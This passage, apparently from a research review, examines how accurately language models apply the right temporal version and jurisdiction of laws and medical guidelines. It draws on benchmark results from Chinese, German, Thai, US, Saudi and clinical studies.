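| GPT-5.6 Luna | none | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | extra high | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low | 0.04 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | extra high | 0.27 | 0.70 |

The model seems to have started treating the Code as unreliable, sometimes wrongly, but this is a guess because the researchers did not analyze the newer models' errors by direction. Claude Opus 5.5 showed no such trade-off, as its scores hardly changed between the lowest and highest effort.

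### Do the models lack the knowledge?

Huang and colleagues argue that models mostly do not use the version of the law in force on the relevant date. They gave the nine models two multiple-choice tests. In the first, the models had to identify whether the text of each of 50 provisions came from the Civil Code or the earlier statute. The provisions were from areas where the Code had made major changes. The models got 88% to 100% right, where guessing would give 50%. The second test had 16 questions about which law governs under a stated condition, such as a contract signed before the Code took effect but performed afterward. All the models scored above 80%.

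A simple reminder also helped a lot. The weaker of two hints was an instruction to consider the timing of events, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity. It did not specify which version to choose, but it raised the old-law score of Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.13 to 0.50 at medium reasoning effort and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.09 to 0.39 in reasoning mode. The stronger hint, which added a short summary of non-retroactivity and its exceptions, raised Qwen3-80B's score from 0.03 to 0.51. Claude Opus 4.6 improved much less, from 0.01 to 0.16 at its highest effort.

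The researchers also ran four models on their own hardware and measured how uncertain each model's next-word predictions were when its reasoning mentioned statutes or their periods of validity. When the models were given a hint, both uncertainty and accuracy rose. The researchers say this is consistent with models reconsidering a choice they would otherwise have made too quickly, but doesn't prove it.

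The researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases, so the results don't show whether a reminder about retroactivity would also make a model apply repealed statutes where the Code governs. The trade-off in the newer models' scores is a reason to check. Until someone tests the hints on Code cases too, the gains are an upper limit on how much such a reminder would help across a mix of cases.

The knowledge tests were also fairly easy, since recognizing the old wording of an inheritance rule requires less than recalling which version of a statute was in force on a certain day. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of recall in eight models, using Chinese statutes and no retrieval. Its nine tasks include dating statutes, ordering the events of a case and deciding whether a time limit has expired. The tasks ask for dates, labels and choices, so they do not test citations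 in a full legal answer.

Three of the tasks concern statutes alone. In one, the model is given the name of a statute and a date, such as the Arbitration Law on 2 March 1998, and must identify the version in force. Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning mode on scored highest on these 452 questions, at 61%. The same model got 93% right when it was given a version and only had to determine whether it was in force on a certain date. It also gave the correct effective date for 86% of versions.

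On average, 85% of errors in naming the version had the right title but the wrong version label. Within this group, GPT-5.4 without reasoning most often left the label out, while LegalOne-8B, a small model trained on legal text, more often added an unnecessary one. Omitted labels may partly reflect how the model words its answer, but the results still weaken the claim that models already have the knowledge they need. Models can usually confirm a version they are shown, but are much less reliable at naming it unprompted.

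### When the wrong version changes the result

The German reviewers discarded questions where both versions of the law led to the same result. Huang and colleagues describe no such step for TALD-Bench. They selected major changes for the test of statutory knowledge, but in the main benchmark they labeled each case by the statutes the court cited. They also note that the Code preserves much of the earlier statutes' content. A model could therefore cite the Code where the court cited the old Contract Law, score zero, and still give the parties the right answer.

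In other cases, applying the wrong version of the law makes the answer wrong. Fan and colleagues describe an inheritance dispute from 2001 to 2004 in which a recorded will conflicted with a notarized one. The old Inheritance Law gave priority to the notarized will. The Civil Code dropped that rule, and the comparison systems, which applied the Code, reached the opposite of the correct conclusion. Nobody has measured how common such cases are in TALD-Bench.

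In *NitiBench+*, Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) tested how the version of the law affects models' answers. They built 1,670 test cases from Thai court decisions and gave 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) the sections of law that the court had relied on, either in the wording in force on the day of the decision or in today's wording. Three models graded the answers from 0 to 10 using the Thai Bar Council's marking scheme.

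In 759 cases, the cited law still existed but had changed since the decision. The amendment had changed the relevant rule in 428 of them and only the wording in the other 331. Using today's text lowered the models' scores by 0.45 points where the rule had changed, but did not lower them where only the wording had. In a further group, where the cited law had been repealed before or after the ruling, the models scored 0.79 points lower without the old text.

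The Thai share of harmless amendments, about 44%, does not carry over to China, where a whole code replaced several statutes at once. But it suggests that some wrong citations in TALD-Bench may not have misled a litigant. The old-law score measures how often a model names the version that the court applied, not how often it would give bad advice. Citing the wrong version is still a failure of scope-faithfulness when the two versions agree, because they may differ in the next case.

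Chinese law allows the Code to govern some earlier events, for instance where the old law had no rule or the new one better protects the parties. TALD-Bench handles these cases correctly because it takes its labels from the court's judgment, whereas labels based only on dates would get them wrong. However, the quality check covered only about 1% of the processed judgments, and it tested whether the software had extracted the text correctly, not whether the court had chosen the right law. The analysis of error types also counts citing both the old and new versions as a mistake. A good lawyer might cite both and explain which one governed, but the required answer format leaves no room for the explanation.

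The Thai researchers also checked 156,650 decisions of four Thai courts and found that 51% cite at least one provision that has since changed. Among Supreme Court decisions, 67% do.

Newer models may do better on such cases. In the autumn of 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 out of 10 on a held-out set of 500 of the Thai cases, working from memory and told the date of the decision. None of the 13 open-weight models scored above 3.7 on the same set. The cited law had changed or was no longer in force in roughly seven of ten cases, so it would be hard for a model that knew only today's law to score that high. But the grade covers the verdict and reasoning as a whole, so it does not show how often the model used the right version of the law.

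### Overruled precedents

Case law has no dated versions to look up, because a precedent keeps its wording after a court overrules it. The evidence that it was overruled is in another opinion. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested whether models could find that evidence when given the full text of the overruling decision, which had a median length of about 17,600 words. The test used 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases, each consisting of an overruling decision and the precedent or precedents it explicitly overruled.

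In the first task, the model had to name every case the decision overruled. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 73% of the pairs and GPT-5 in 71%, while the other three scored between 1% and 33%. Some answers named only one of several overruled cases, or named a case the court merely discussed. One small model answered that a 1914 decision had overruled a case from 1925.

The second task, which should have been simpler, named both cases and asked whether the later one had overruled the earlier. The correct answer was always yes. GPT-5 got 75% right, but wrongly said no in 55 of the 236 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 42% right and answered "unknown" in most of the remaining pairs. When the researchers reversed the question and asked whether the earlier case had overruled the later one, both models were right every time. They could evidently compare two dates, so the difficulty was in reading the opinion.

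GPT-5 also did much worse with older decisions. In the first task, it got 82% right for overrulings since 1954, 54% for those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% for those before 1882, although the last figure is based on only 17 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell less, from 75% to 65%.

These results bear on scope only indirectly. The models never had to choose an authority for a client's problem, and they received the decisive document, which an ordinary user would not know to supply. The study does suggest that retrieving the overruling case may not be enough. Lexis+ AI, a commercial product, made the same kind of mistake when it cited *People v. Lopez* for the rule that *Lopez* rejected. The two leading models in this test date from 2025, and their successors may read long opinions better.

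### Is there a general bias toward newer law?

Prior and colleagues describe their evidence of a bias toward recent law as mixed. Among questions about older law, they compared scores for facts before and after 30 October 2014. Scores were 0.04 to 0.06 higher on average for the more recent facts. The difference was statistically significant only with web search, where it was 0.20 to 0.24. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favor recent content, and do not claim that the models themselves have a robust bias.

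That caution is right, but their comparison is a poor test of bias toward newer law. Every question in it requires a version that the legislature has since replaced. A model that always applied today's text would go wrong on facts from both 2008 and 2020, so the lack of a difference between the two groups isn't evidence against the bias. The comparison can detect a decline in accuracy as the facts get older, but that decline could have other causes, such as fewer old texts online.

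The version marks, which rate how far an answer applied the right version of the law, are more direct evidence. In closed-book tests, the three models tested on older law earned full version marks on only 12% to 35% of single-provision questions. This is consistent with a bias toward newer law, but the judge did not record which version a model used instead. Some low marks came from refusals, and others may reflect a missing provision or an even older text.

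Huang and colleagues counted errors in each direction, so their evidence is better. The gap is very large and appears in all nine models and in the newer ones they added. But it concerns one exceptional reform. The Civil Code has a new name and replaced whole statutes, so a model that associates Chinese private law with the Code will cite it by default. An amendment to section 574b changes one word and leaves the name and number the same. Models might favor the newer text much less in that case, or they might favor the older text, as they did in the German questions about amendments that came after training.

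Models' bias toward newer law is well established for closed-book citations across the Chinese reform, but has not yet been proven for ordinary amendments. The German questions about older law could help settle whether ordinary amendments produce it too, because the old and new versions of the law give different results in each question. Someone would need to review the wrong answers and record which version the model applied.

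## Do models answer from the law of the right country or state?

AK Niederösterreich (2026), the chamber of labor that advises employees in Lower Austria, reported in August that its members increasingly consult tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini before they call, and that these tools very often confuse German and Austrian employment law. The Local's *Why AI can give you the wrong advice about your employment rights* (2026), which covers the chamber's warning, uses dismissal deadlines as an example. An employee in Austria generally has two weeks to challenge a dismissal in court, while the standard deadline in Germany is three weeks, so someone in Austria who relies on the German rule could lose the case by filing in the third week.

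The chamber based its warning on advisers' experience and gave no count or transcripts. It also ended its press release by recommending an appointment with its own staff. The chamber did not say whether the answers cited sources, or whether the members had told the chatbot they were in Austria.

Whether the user named Austria matters because two different mistakes could produce an answer based on German law. The model either defaulted to German law because the user named no country, or applied it even though the user named Austria. An answer can also be wrong without any mix-up between countries, because the model has learned Austrian law poorly.

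The remedy for an answer based on the wrong jurisdiction's law depends on whether the user named the jurisdiction. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, list a missing jurisdiction and "cross-jurisdiction transfer" as separate stress tests for legal AI. When the jurisdiction is missing, they say the system should give limited procedural information and ask for specifics. Asking would not help with a model that ignores the country the user has already named.

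### When the user names no country

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested whether the language of a question changes which country a model assumes. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", and removed anything that pointed to a particular country. They gave seven models each prompt in English and in Mandarin Chinese. Four of the models came from US developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

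Each model answered under three system prompts, which are instructions that come before the user's question. One was empty, one told the model to be helpful and concise, and one told it to give only a single answer. A bilingual annotator labeled each of the 2,520 answers with the country whose rules or institutions it mainly described, but did not score citations. A second annotator relabeled 150 answers and agreed on 83% of them.

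| System prompt | English prompt, US framework | Chinese prompt, Chinese framework |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| "Helpful" | 25% | 45% |
| Single answer only | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Wang and Suresh give the pooled figures in the last row. The other two rows are calculated from their separate results for the US and Chinese models.

The 74.5% figure applies only when the instructions pushed the model to commit to one answer. With no system prompt, most answers to English prompts either compared several countries or stayed general. But about half of the answers to Chinese prompts described Chinese rules under every system prompt, even without instructions to commit to one answer.

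The pattern held in all seven models, and the language of the prompt mattered more than where the developer was based. When models from Chinese developers had to give a single answer to an English prompt, they chose a US framework 81% of the time, compared with 70% for models from US developers. With no system prompt, only about 1% of answers to Chinese-language prompts used a US framework alone. Someone in California who asks about unemployment insurance in Chinese therefore has good reason to mention California.

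These rates do not measure how often a model misleads people. The annotator gave the same label to an answer that opened with "In the United States" and to one that mentioned the IRS without naming the country. The first answer is scope-faithful even if the reader lives elsewhere, because it states which country it covers. The assumed country may also be right for most users, since many people who ask in Chinese about pensions presumably mean pensions in China. And the prompts were bare noun phrases, while people asking for help often mention a place or an agency.

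Two British tests used more realistic questions, though neither gives a rate for this error. By June 2024, The Open University had asked ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Microsoft Bing and Google Bard six questions of the kind its free law clinic receives. The first answers often relied on American law, frequently without making that clear. The newer models in Wang and Suresh's audit were more careful with English prompts when nothing pushed them to commit. That may be progress, but the audit and the Open University test are too different to measure it.

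The other test comes from the consumer organization Which? and dates from September 2025. In *Can you trust AI?*, Laughlin reports that experts reviewed 228 answers from six AI tools to 40 common questions about money, law, health and consumer rights. The tools often missed that rules can differ between parts of the UK, especially on legal questions. Which? ran the test from a UK internet address, which may have steered the tools toward British law but would not have shown whether Scots or English law applied. Which? advises people to name England and Wales, or Scotland, in the question.

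Several of the tools supplied sources, and Microsoft told Which? that Copilot's answers include linked citations. But Which? published no example of a citation paired with a rule from the wrong part of the UK. Like the Austrian warning, its findings show that people get wrong-jurisdiction answers in ordinary use. They don't show how often those answers come with a real citation.

### When the user names the state

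Even when the user names the place, a model may give an answer that is correct only for somewhere else. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) looked for such errors in Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Medicaid income limits differ by state, and official tables express them as percentages of the federal poverty level. Feng asked for the limits for pregnant women, infants and parents in the 50 states and the District of Columbia, for a total of 153 items. Every question named the state, defined the limit exactly and asked for the value as of July 2025.

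Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered closed-book, with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. They returned only a number, so there were no citations to assess. Feng asked each question twice and counted a substitution only if the model gave the same wrong number both times. By the study's main measure, GPT-5.6 Sol returned another state's current limit for 25 items, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so for 10. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's 405% as the limit for infants in New Mexico.

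It is hard to count these errors by checking whether each wrong number matches the limit in another state. The 51 jurisdictions have 30 to 36 different values for each limit, so a wrong number will often match one of them by chance. It may also be a number that the state in the question has used itself.

Claude gave 41% as the limit for parents in Oklahoma. This was probably an outdated figure, since Oklahoma's limit was 41% in 2018. But 41% is also Iowa's current limit, so a check against current limits alone would record that Claude had confused the two states. By contrast, its answer of 218% for Indiana is Kentucky's limit and matches no Indiana limit from 2018 to 2025.

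A state's Medicaid income limit can also be correctly stated in two ways. Medicaid disregards income equal to 5 percentage points of the federal poverty level, and some tables add those points to the limit while others don't. If a model gives the right state's limit in one form and the table used to check it uses the other, the model's number may match a different state's limit.

Feng therefore compared each wrong answer with the asked state's own values before looking at other states. The count fell as the list of those values grew:

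| Wrong answers that count as substitutions | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| All that match another state's limit | 37 | 47 |
| Excluding the asked state's other form and values from three earlier editions of the data book | 16 | 32 |
| Excluding its values from every edition from 2018 to 2024 (main measure) | 10 | 25 |
| Also excluding any other number in the asked state's rows of the data book | 8 | 15 |

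Feng's headline finding, from comparing the first row with the last, is that leaving out the asked state's own records makes the count three to five times as high. Compared with the main measure, the obvious method inflates Claude's count by a factor of 3.7 and GPT's by 1.9.

The strictest count may not be the most accurate. It sensibly excludes answers that give the right state's limit for the wrong group of people, since the error there is about the group and not the state. But each number added to the list of exclusions can also hide a real substitution that happens to match it. The count could also be too high, because Feng did not check values from before 2018, and a few of the remaining substitutions may be very old figures from the right state. A fair summary is 15 to 25 items for GPT-5.6 Sol (roughly 10% to 16% of the questions) and 8 to 10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 (roughly 5% to 7%).

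The gap between the two models is also less certain than it appears. Claude gave the same answer twice on 77% of items and GPT on 93%, so requiring both answers to agree excludes more of Claude's errors. If only one of the two answers has to match, the counts are 27 and 34, and the difference is not statistically significant.

Of Claude's 51 repeated errors, 22 were out-of-date values from the right state, more than twice the number of substitutions. GPT-5.6 Sol's 62 errors included more substitutions (25) than out-of-date values (16).

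A match with another state's limit also does not prove that the model drew on that state's law. Feng tested one possible mechanism, in which a limit that the model has learned well for one state turns up as its answer for others. The test found no significant sign of this in either model, but it could use only the 35 states with a unique value, so it might have missed a modest effect. The results do not apply to systems that look up the answer. Retrieval would presumably help with a table of limits, but some commercial legal research products that retrieve documents still cited authority from the wrong jurisdiction in the 2024 Stanford audit.

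### The same facts under three legal systems

Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested substitution in *CROSSLEX* using legal conclusions instead of numbers, and also scored citations. In their benchmark, CrossLex, models are asked how the same facts would come out under the law of China, California and Germany. In one example, a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may depend on a guardian's ratification. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany, the contract may need a legal representative's consent or later approval.

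CrossLex has 6,149 questions on 55 legal issues, in three formats. The simplest is a multiple-choice question about one named jurisdiction. In the next, the model chooses the correct set of conclusions for all three jurisdictions. In the hardest, it matches a conclusion from a pool to each jurisdiction. Some wrong options attach one legal system's rule to another, to catch models that confuse jurisdictions. Others reverse the outcome or state a rule too broadly.

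| Model | One jurisdiction | Set of three conclusions | Matching, all three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6% | 98.1% | 43.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3% | 98.7% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 99.1% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8% | 99.6% | 71.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can identify plausible legal conclusions but often fail to connect each one to the right legal system. The results are consistent with this, but confusion between jurisdictions may not explain the whole drop. The main results do not show how often a model chose an option with swapped jurisdictions rather than another wrong option.

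In the matching questions, GPT-5.6 got each individual jurisdiction right 47% to 51% of the time, only slightly more often than it got all three right. So when it missed one, it usually missed all three. A model that only swapped Germany and China would still get California right. Something besides swapping jurisdictions must have contributed to the errors, perhaps the answer format.

The low scores on the matching questions are even more puzzling given how the researchers selected questions. They kept a question only if GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro independently agreed on the answer and cited acceptable sources. Legally trained reviewers then checked the questions that passed. This filter helps explain the near-perfect scores in the first two formats, but it also applied to the matching questions, where close successors of two of those models got fewer than half right.

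The citation scores are low even where the answers are correct. Yang and colleagues use an F1 score, which combines the share of cited sources that are right with the share of the right sources that the model cited. GPT-5.6 scored 60.0 on questions about one jurisdiction and 18.7 on the matching questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60.6 and 51.5. The score does not separate citations to the wrong country's law from citations to the wrong section of the right law, so it does not measure how often models cite the wrong jurisdiction.

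### When the model hardly knows the law

Some of the weaker models in CrossLex did much worse on one legal system than another, even when the question named only that system. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 96% of the questions about Chinese law correctly, 86% of those about Californian law and 73% of those about German law. The small model Qwen3-8B scored 95%, 90% and 57%. These models may just know less German law and may not be applying foreign rules.

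The gap can be much wider for a law that few people write about online. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, compared models' knowledge of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) with their knowledge of Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law. The benchmark has 60 questions on each law, in Arabic and English. Some ask which article governs a subject, such as transfers of data abroad. Others suggest an article for the model to confirm or reject, or ask for an article that does not exist. The models answered closed-book but had to name an article where one applied, so this study does test citations. They could also reply that there was no such article or that they were unsure.

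Alrajeh ran three freely available models from 5 to 7 July 2026. When asked directly for the governing article, GPT-OSS-120B named the right one 94% of the time for the GDPR and 7% for the Saudi law. Nemotron-3-Super-120B scored 100% and 13%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, scored 100% and 40%. Usage limits stopped the study after 372 of 720 planned answers. Only 55 of the 372 came from Gemini, so its figures are the least certain. The gap between the two laws is still far too large for the small sample to explain. Stronger paid models might do better, but Alrajeh did not test any.

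The language of the question made no consistent difference. GPT-OSS-120B did somewhat better in Arabic, and the other two models did somewhat better in English. Language had a large effect in Wang and Suresh's audit, but their prompts didn't specify a country, while Alrajeh's questions named the law. Language seems to influence which country's law a model applies when the question doesn't specify one, and to matter much less when it does.

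Alrajeh counts 60% to 77% of the direct answers on the Saudi law as "fabrication", a label that needs care. It covers three errors:

- The model cites an existing article that deals with something else, so the citation lacks support.
- The model cites an article number that the law does not contain, so the source does not exist.
- The model describes the content of an article that has been repealed, which is an error of scope.

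Scope-faithfulness concerns only the last of these, and there is very little evidence on it here. In two of four answers, the models attributed content to Article 32, the only repealed article in the Saudi law. Most of the fabrications seem to be of the first kind, because the models generally stayed within the Saudi law's numbering. On questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations were within three articles of the right one.

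The models had the most trouble with questions about deadlines. The 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach applies in Saudi Arabia, but it appears in the Saudi law's implementing regulations rather than in the law itself. When asked which article of the law sets such a deadline, the models wrongly named an article in six of nine answers.

The study also includes a small test of whether models substitute GDPR article numbers for Saudi ones. Some questions asked about rights that the GDPR grants and the Saudi law does not, such as the right to data portability in Article 20 of the GDPR. A model that confused the two laws might answer "Article 20", but this never happened in 15 answers. This is evidence against the copying of article numbers, but it doesn't rule out models transferring the right itself. A model that invents a Saudi basis for data portability has still accepted a European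 right as Saudi law, although here the question suggested it.

Models can also name the right statute for a place and then misstate it. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) asked three models to name the law relevant to legal problems in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Only 0.5% of the responses named a law that did not exist. The other hallucinations cited a nonexistent section of a real law or misdescribed what the law provides. For a given problem and city, all three models named the same law only about 40% of the time. Some of that disagreement is harmless, since the models drew on several statutes for family questions in London, while California has a single Family Code.

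## Do medical answers rest on guidelines that are out of date or meant for elsewhere?

Treatment before surgery for localized rectal cancer sometimes works so well that doctors can no longer find the tumor. In 2021 the Spanish Society of Medical Oncology and two partner groups did not formally recommend skipping surgery in such cases, an approach called watch and wait. They thought doctors might reserve it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. By 2025 they had concluded that watch and wait controls the cancer about as well as surgery and advised doctors to present it as an option.

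The 2021 guideline makes surgery the next step for most of these patients, while the 2025 guideline lets them choose close monitoring instead. An AI system that accurately cites the 2021 edition today could lead someone to have an operation without knowing there was an alternative.

Which edition applies is usually clearer in medicine than in law. A patient treated today should normally get the treatment recommended today, even if the illness began under an older guideline. Old editions matter mainly to people interpreting past trials or judging past treatment. But a guideline can go out of date before anyone replaces it, so even a system that always cites the latest edition may give outdated advice. *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines*, a systematic review, describes an older study that found 13 of 17 guidelines needed updating and estimated that half of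 guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years.

### How well do models know current recommendations?

The rectal cancer example comes from TempoMed-Bench, a test that Guan, Jin and colleagues built from several hundred changes in medical guidelines and described in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026). They searched a free archive of biomedical papers for successive guidelines by the same organization on the same topic. One language model extracted recommendations that had changed and a second checked them, which produced 721 multiple-choice questions. Each question gives the organization and the year, and the options are the current recommendation, the superseded one, two other plausible answers and "I don't know".

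In closed-book testing, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and GPT-4.1 71.1%. GPT-4o chose it only 45% of the time, largely because it chose "I don't know" on 37% of questions. The open-weight models, most of them small, scored between 46% and 60%.

Models did much better on one famous guideline, the Infectious Diseases Society of America's guideline for treating COVID-19. *Do Knowledge Cutoffs Drive Clinical Accuracy?* has 363 multiple-choice questions about how it changed between August 2021 and June 2023. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B all scored above 90%. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, whose training data ended before the newer version appeared, did significantly worse.

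The paper concludes that the freshness of the training data makes the difference, not just the size of the model. Its comparison of five models can't really separate these effects, because the two models with older data also belong to weaker generations, and Llama-2-13B is less than a fifth the size of Llama-3.3-70B.

Guan and colleagues found no comparable break in their own data, where accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines got newer and did not drop sharply at a model's training cutoff. They suggest that newer recommendations appear less often in training data because fewer people have written about them yet. This could also explain why GPT-5, which was given both tests, did so much better on COVID-19. Treatments for that disease were in the news for years, while TempoMed-Bench includes topics such as safety checklists for radiotherapy departments. Models were similarly far more accurate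 on the articles of the EU's data protection law than on those of its Saudi counterpart.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, found the same gradual decline using a different kind of source. They built MedRevQA, a set of 16,501 questions, from the abstracts of Cochrane systematic reviews, which pool the available studies on a question. These reviews are not guidelines, but they are comparable here because Cochrane updates many of them. Eight models had to say from memory whether the evidence supported a treatment, refuted it or was insufficient. The average score of five of these models was lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. All the models had training cutoffs in 2023, so the cutoffs explain only the last year or two of the drop.

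### Do models fall back on the old answer?

When GPT-5 answered a TempoMed-Bench question wrongly, it usually chose the superseded recommendation. It did so on 15% of questions and chose one of the two other wrong answers on 3%, probably because it had memorized the older guideline.

The wording of the options may also contribute. In a published sample question about radiotherapy checklists, one wrong answer would remove human verification altogether, which few readers would choose. The superseded answer is sensible, and the current one is the longest and most thorough. A model could rank these options reasonably without recalling either guideline.

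Vladika and colleagues looked more directly at questions whose answers had changed. Cochrane had reviewed 1,535 of their research questions more than once, and its verdict changed on 512. The researchers checked all 512 by hand and called this subset MedChangeQA. Depending on the model, between 32% and 41% of answers to these questions matched the outdated verdict, including 39% of GPT-4o's.

The paper describes this as consistent reliance on outdated knowledge, but the percentages are weak evidence for that. There are only three possible verdicts, so a model guessing at random would pick the outdated one a third of the time. Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 matched the newest verdicts better than the old ones. More persuasively, the researchers read the models' explanations and found that references to outdated studies were the most common reason for a wrong verdict.

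The researchers also looked for the source of the old knowledge in training data, which is possible for OLMo 2 because its developers publish the text they train on. They searched that text for the title of every review in MedRevQA. Older titles appeared more often, presumably because people have had more time to cite and discuss them. This doesn't show that the imbalance causes outdated answers, and OLMo 2 gave the smallest share of outdated answers of the eight models.

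One answer in the study clearly relied on a real but outdated citation. Asked whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature or very small babies, Mistral 24B answered that they do and cited a 2014 Cochrane review. The reviewers did write in 2014 that the evidence strongly supported a change in practice. In the 2023 update, however, the reviewers rated the evidence as low to moderate in certainty and called for further large trials.

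Without being asked for a source, Mistral mentioned Cochrane in 783 of its 16,501 answers, while GPT-4o mentioned it in two. Vladika and colleagues note that many of the reviews the models mentioned were a decade old. They did not count how many had been updated, and a review that old may still be the latest on its question.

### Altered advice is not old advice

*Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that looks much worse. GPT-4o endorsed 90% of current recommendations but rejected only 39.5% of "outdated" ones. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 92% and 28%.

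The outdated recommendations in the DriftMedQA benchmark are invented. The researchers took 195 current recommendations, mainly on diabetes and HIV, and altered each by hand to contradict the original. For example, they might raise a blood sugar threshold, replace one drug class with another or change "may consider" to "should recommend". A language model then wrote 4,290 clinical scenarios around both versions, adding details such as a patient's self-diagnosis or income. Seven models had to endorse or reject the advice in each scenario.

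Most of these altered recommendations may never have appeared in any guideline, in which case a model could not have learned them from an old one. A model that endorses one has missed a wrong detail or agrees too readily. DriftMedQA therefore measures how well models reject altered advice. A model that relied heavily on real guidelines from 2015 might do well on it, as long as the invented versions also differed from the 2015 text.

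The models' readiness to agree seems to explain much of the result. A model that endorsed everything would average 50% across the two halves of the test, and GPT-4o had the best average, at 65%. Given its two scores, it must have accepted both contradictory recommendations in at least half of the pairs. Ministral-8B, a much smaller model, rejected 80% of the altered advice.

This is still relevant to a doctor who half remembers an old dosing rule and asks a chatbot to confirm it, but it doesn't show how often a chatbot would give the old rule unprompted.

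### Can models say what a guideline used to recommend?

For each question, TempoMed-Bench also has a version about the older guideline. In one example, a 45-year-old Korean woman with a body mass index (BMI) of 24.2 has a large waist, fatty liver and blood sugar in the diabetic range. She asks whether she meets the criteria for obesity, and the two versions of the question differ only in the year. Under the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity's 2022 guideline she doesn't, because her BMI is below 25. Under the 2024 guideline her waist measurement confirms excess body fat, and her diabetes and fatty liver make it "clinical obesity".

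Changing the year greatly reduced accuracy. Depending on the model, the score on older guidelines was 25% to 54% of the score on newer ones. This resembles the bias toward newer laws that models showed with Chinese statutes, although the accuracy scores don't measure how many of the wrong answers gave the newer recommendation.

A stricter test prompted models to agree or disagree with the old and the new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Correct answers would switch from the old recommendation to the new one in the year the guideline changed. GPT-5's answers did this for 3.6% of the guideline changes, apparently 2 of 55. For 78% of the changes, its answers followed no consistent pattern.

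That failure rate is partly due to the scoring. The researchers expected a model to agree with the old recommendation in every year before the update, including years before the old guideline existed. The earliest superseded guideline in the benchmark dates from 2001, so no question about 2000 has a proper answer. The year of a change can also be ambiguous. The "2024" Korean guideline, for example, appeared in a journal in 2025.

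These errors about past guidelines matter less to most patients than errors about current advice, but they are important to a lawyer or hospital reviewer checking whether a treatment in 2019 followed the guideline of the time.

### What happens when models can search

Guan and colleagues repeated both kinds of question with ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical search tools, and Biomni, an AI agent for biomedical research. Both let a model search the medical literature.

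| Model | Search system | Correct on newer guidelines | Correct on older guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 78.1% | 27.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | ToolUniverse | 76.9% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | Biomni | 79.2% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5 | none | 79.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-5 | ToolUniverse | 85.3% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5 | Biomni | 76.6% | 43.6% |

The scores without search are higher here than in the main test, where GPT-5 got 70.7%. The paper does not explain the gap. The order of the options may be the reason, because the questions were originally written with the current recommendation first and the main test also used rearranged versions. The comparison between rows is probably more reliable than the absolute numbers.

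ToolUniverse helped GPT-5 considerably, especially with older guidelines, but the other combinations of tool and model changed the results little. Their small effect is surprising because each question names the organization and year, which should make the guideline easy to search for. Patients would rarely include either in a question.

The researchers blame conflicting documents. In the failure they describe, the question was about follow-up after treatment for a rare digestive tumor under a 2022 Spanish guideline. The search found that guideline along with others from 2011 to 2023, and the model answered incorrectly. The model may also have lacked the recommendation it needed, because the system fetched only the 2022 guideline's abstract, which contains no follow-up schedule.

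Simpler kinds of retrieval also had mixed results. When Vladika and colleagues added the abstract of the first PubMed search result to each MedChangeQA question, five models' scores rose by 3 to 16 points, but the best reached only 42 out of 100. When Wu and colleagues gave models passages from a collection of only current recommendations, every model became better at endorsing current advice. However, two small models became worse at rejecting the altered versions, even though nothing in the collection supported them.

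### Do audits of clinical tools check for current guidelines?

None of these tests required citations. Most gave the models a fixed set of answers, so these tests cannot show which guideline a model would cite if a doctor asked what to do. A model might choose the current treatment from a list but cite the 2021 edition when writing freely. Audits of tools that supply references are closer to ordinary use.

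On this question, researchers have most closely examined OpenEvidence, a RAG system for clinicians that lists references with its answers. In *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) checked all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned for 150 standard prompts. They confirmed no fabricated references, and most were recent papers in prominent journals. They did not check whether the references supported the answers.

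A source's publication year doesn't show whether its guidance is still current. A paper from 2024 may describe a guideline that was replaced in 2025, while a guideline from 2018 may still be in force. An auditor therefore has to check whether each cited guideline has a later edition.

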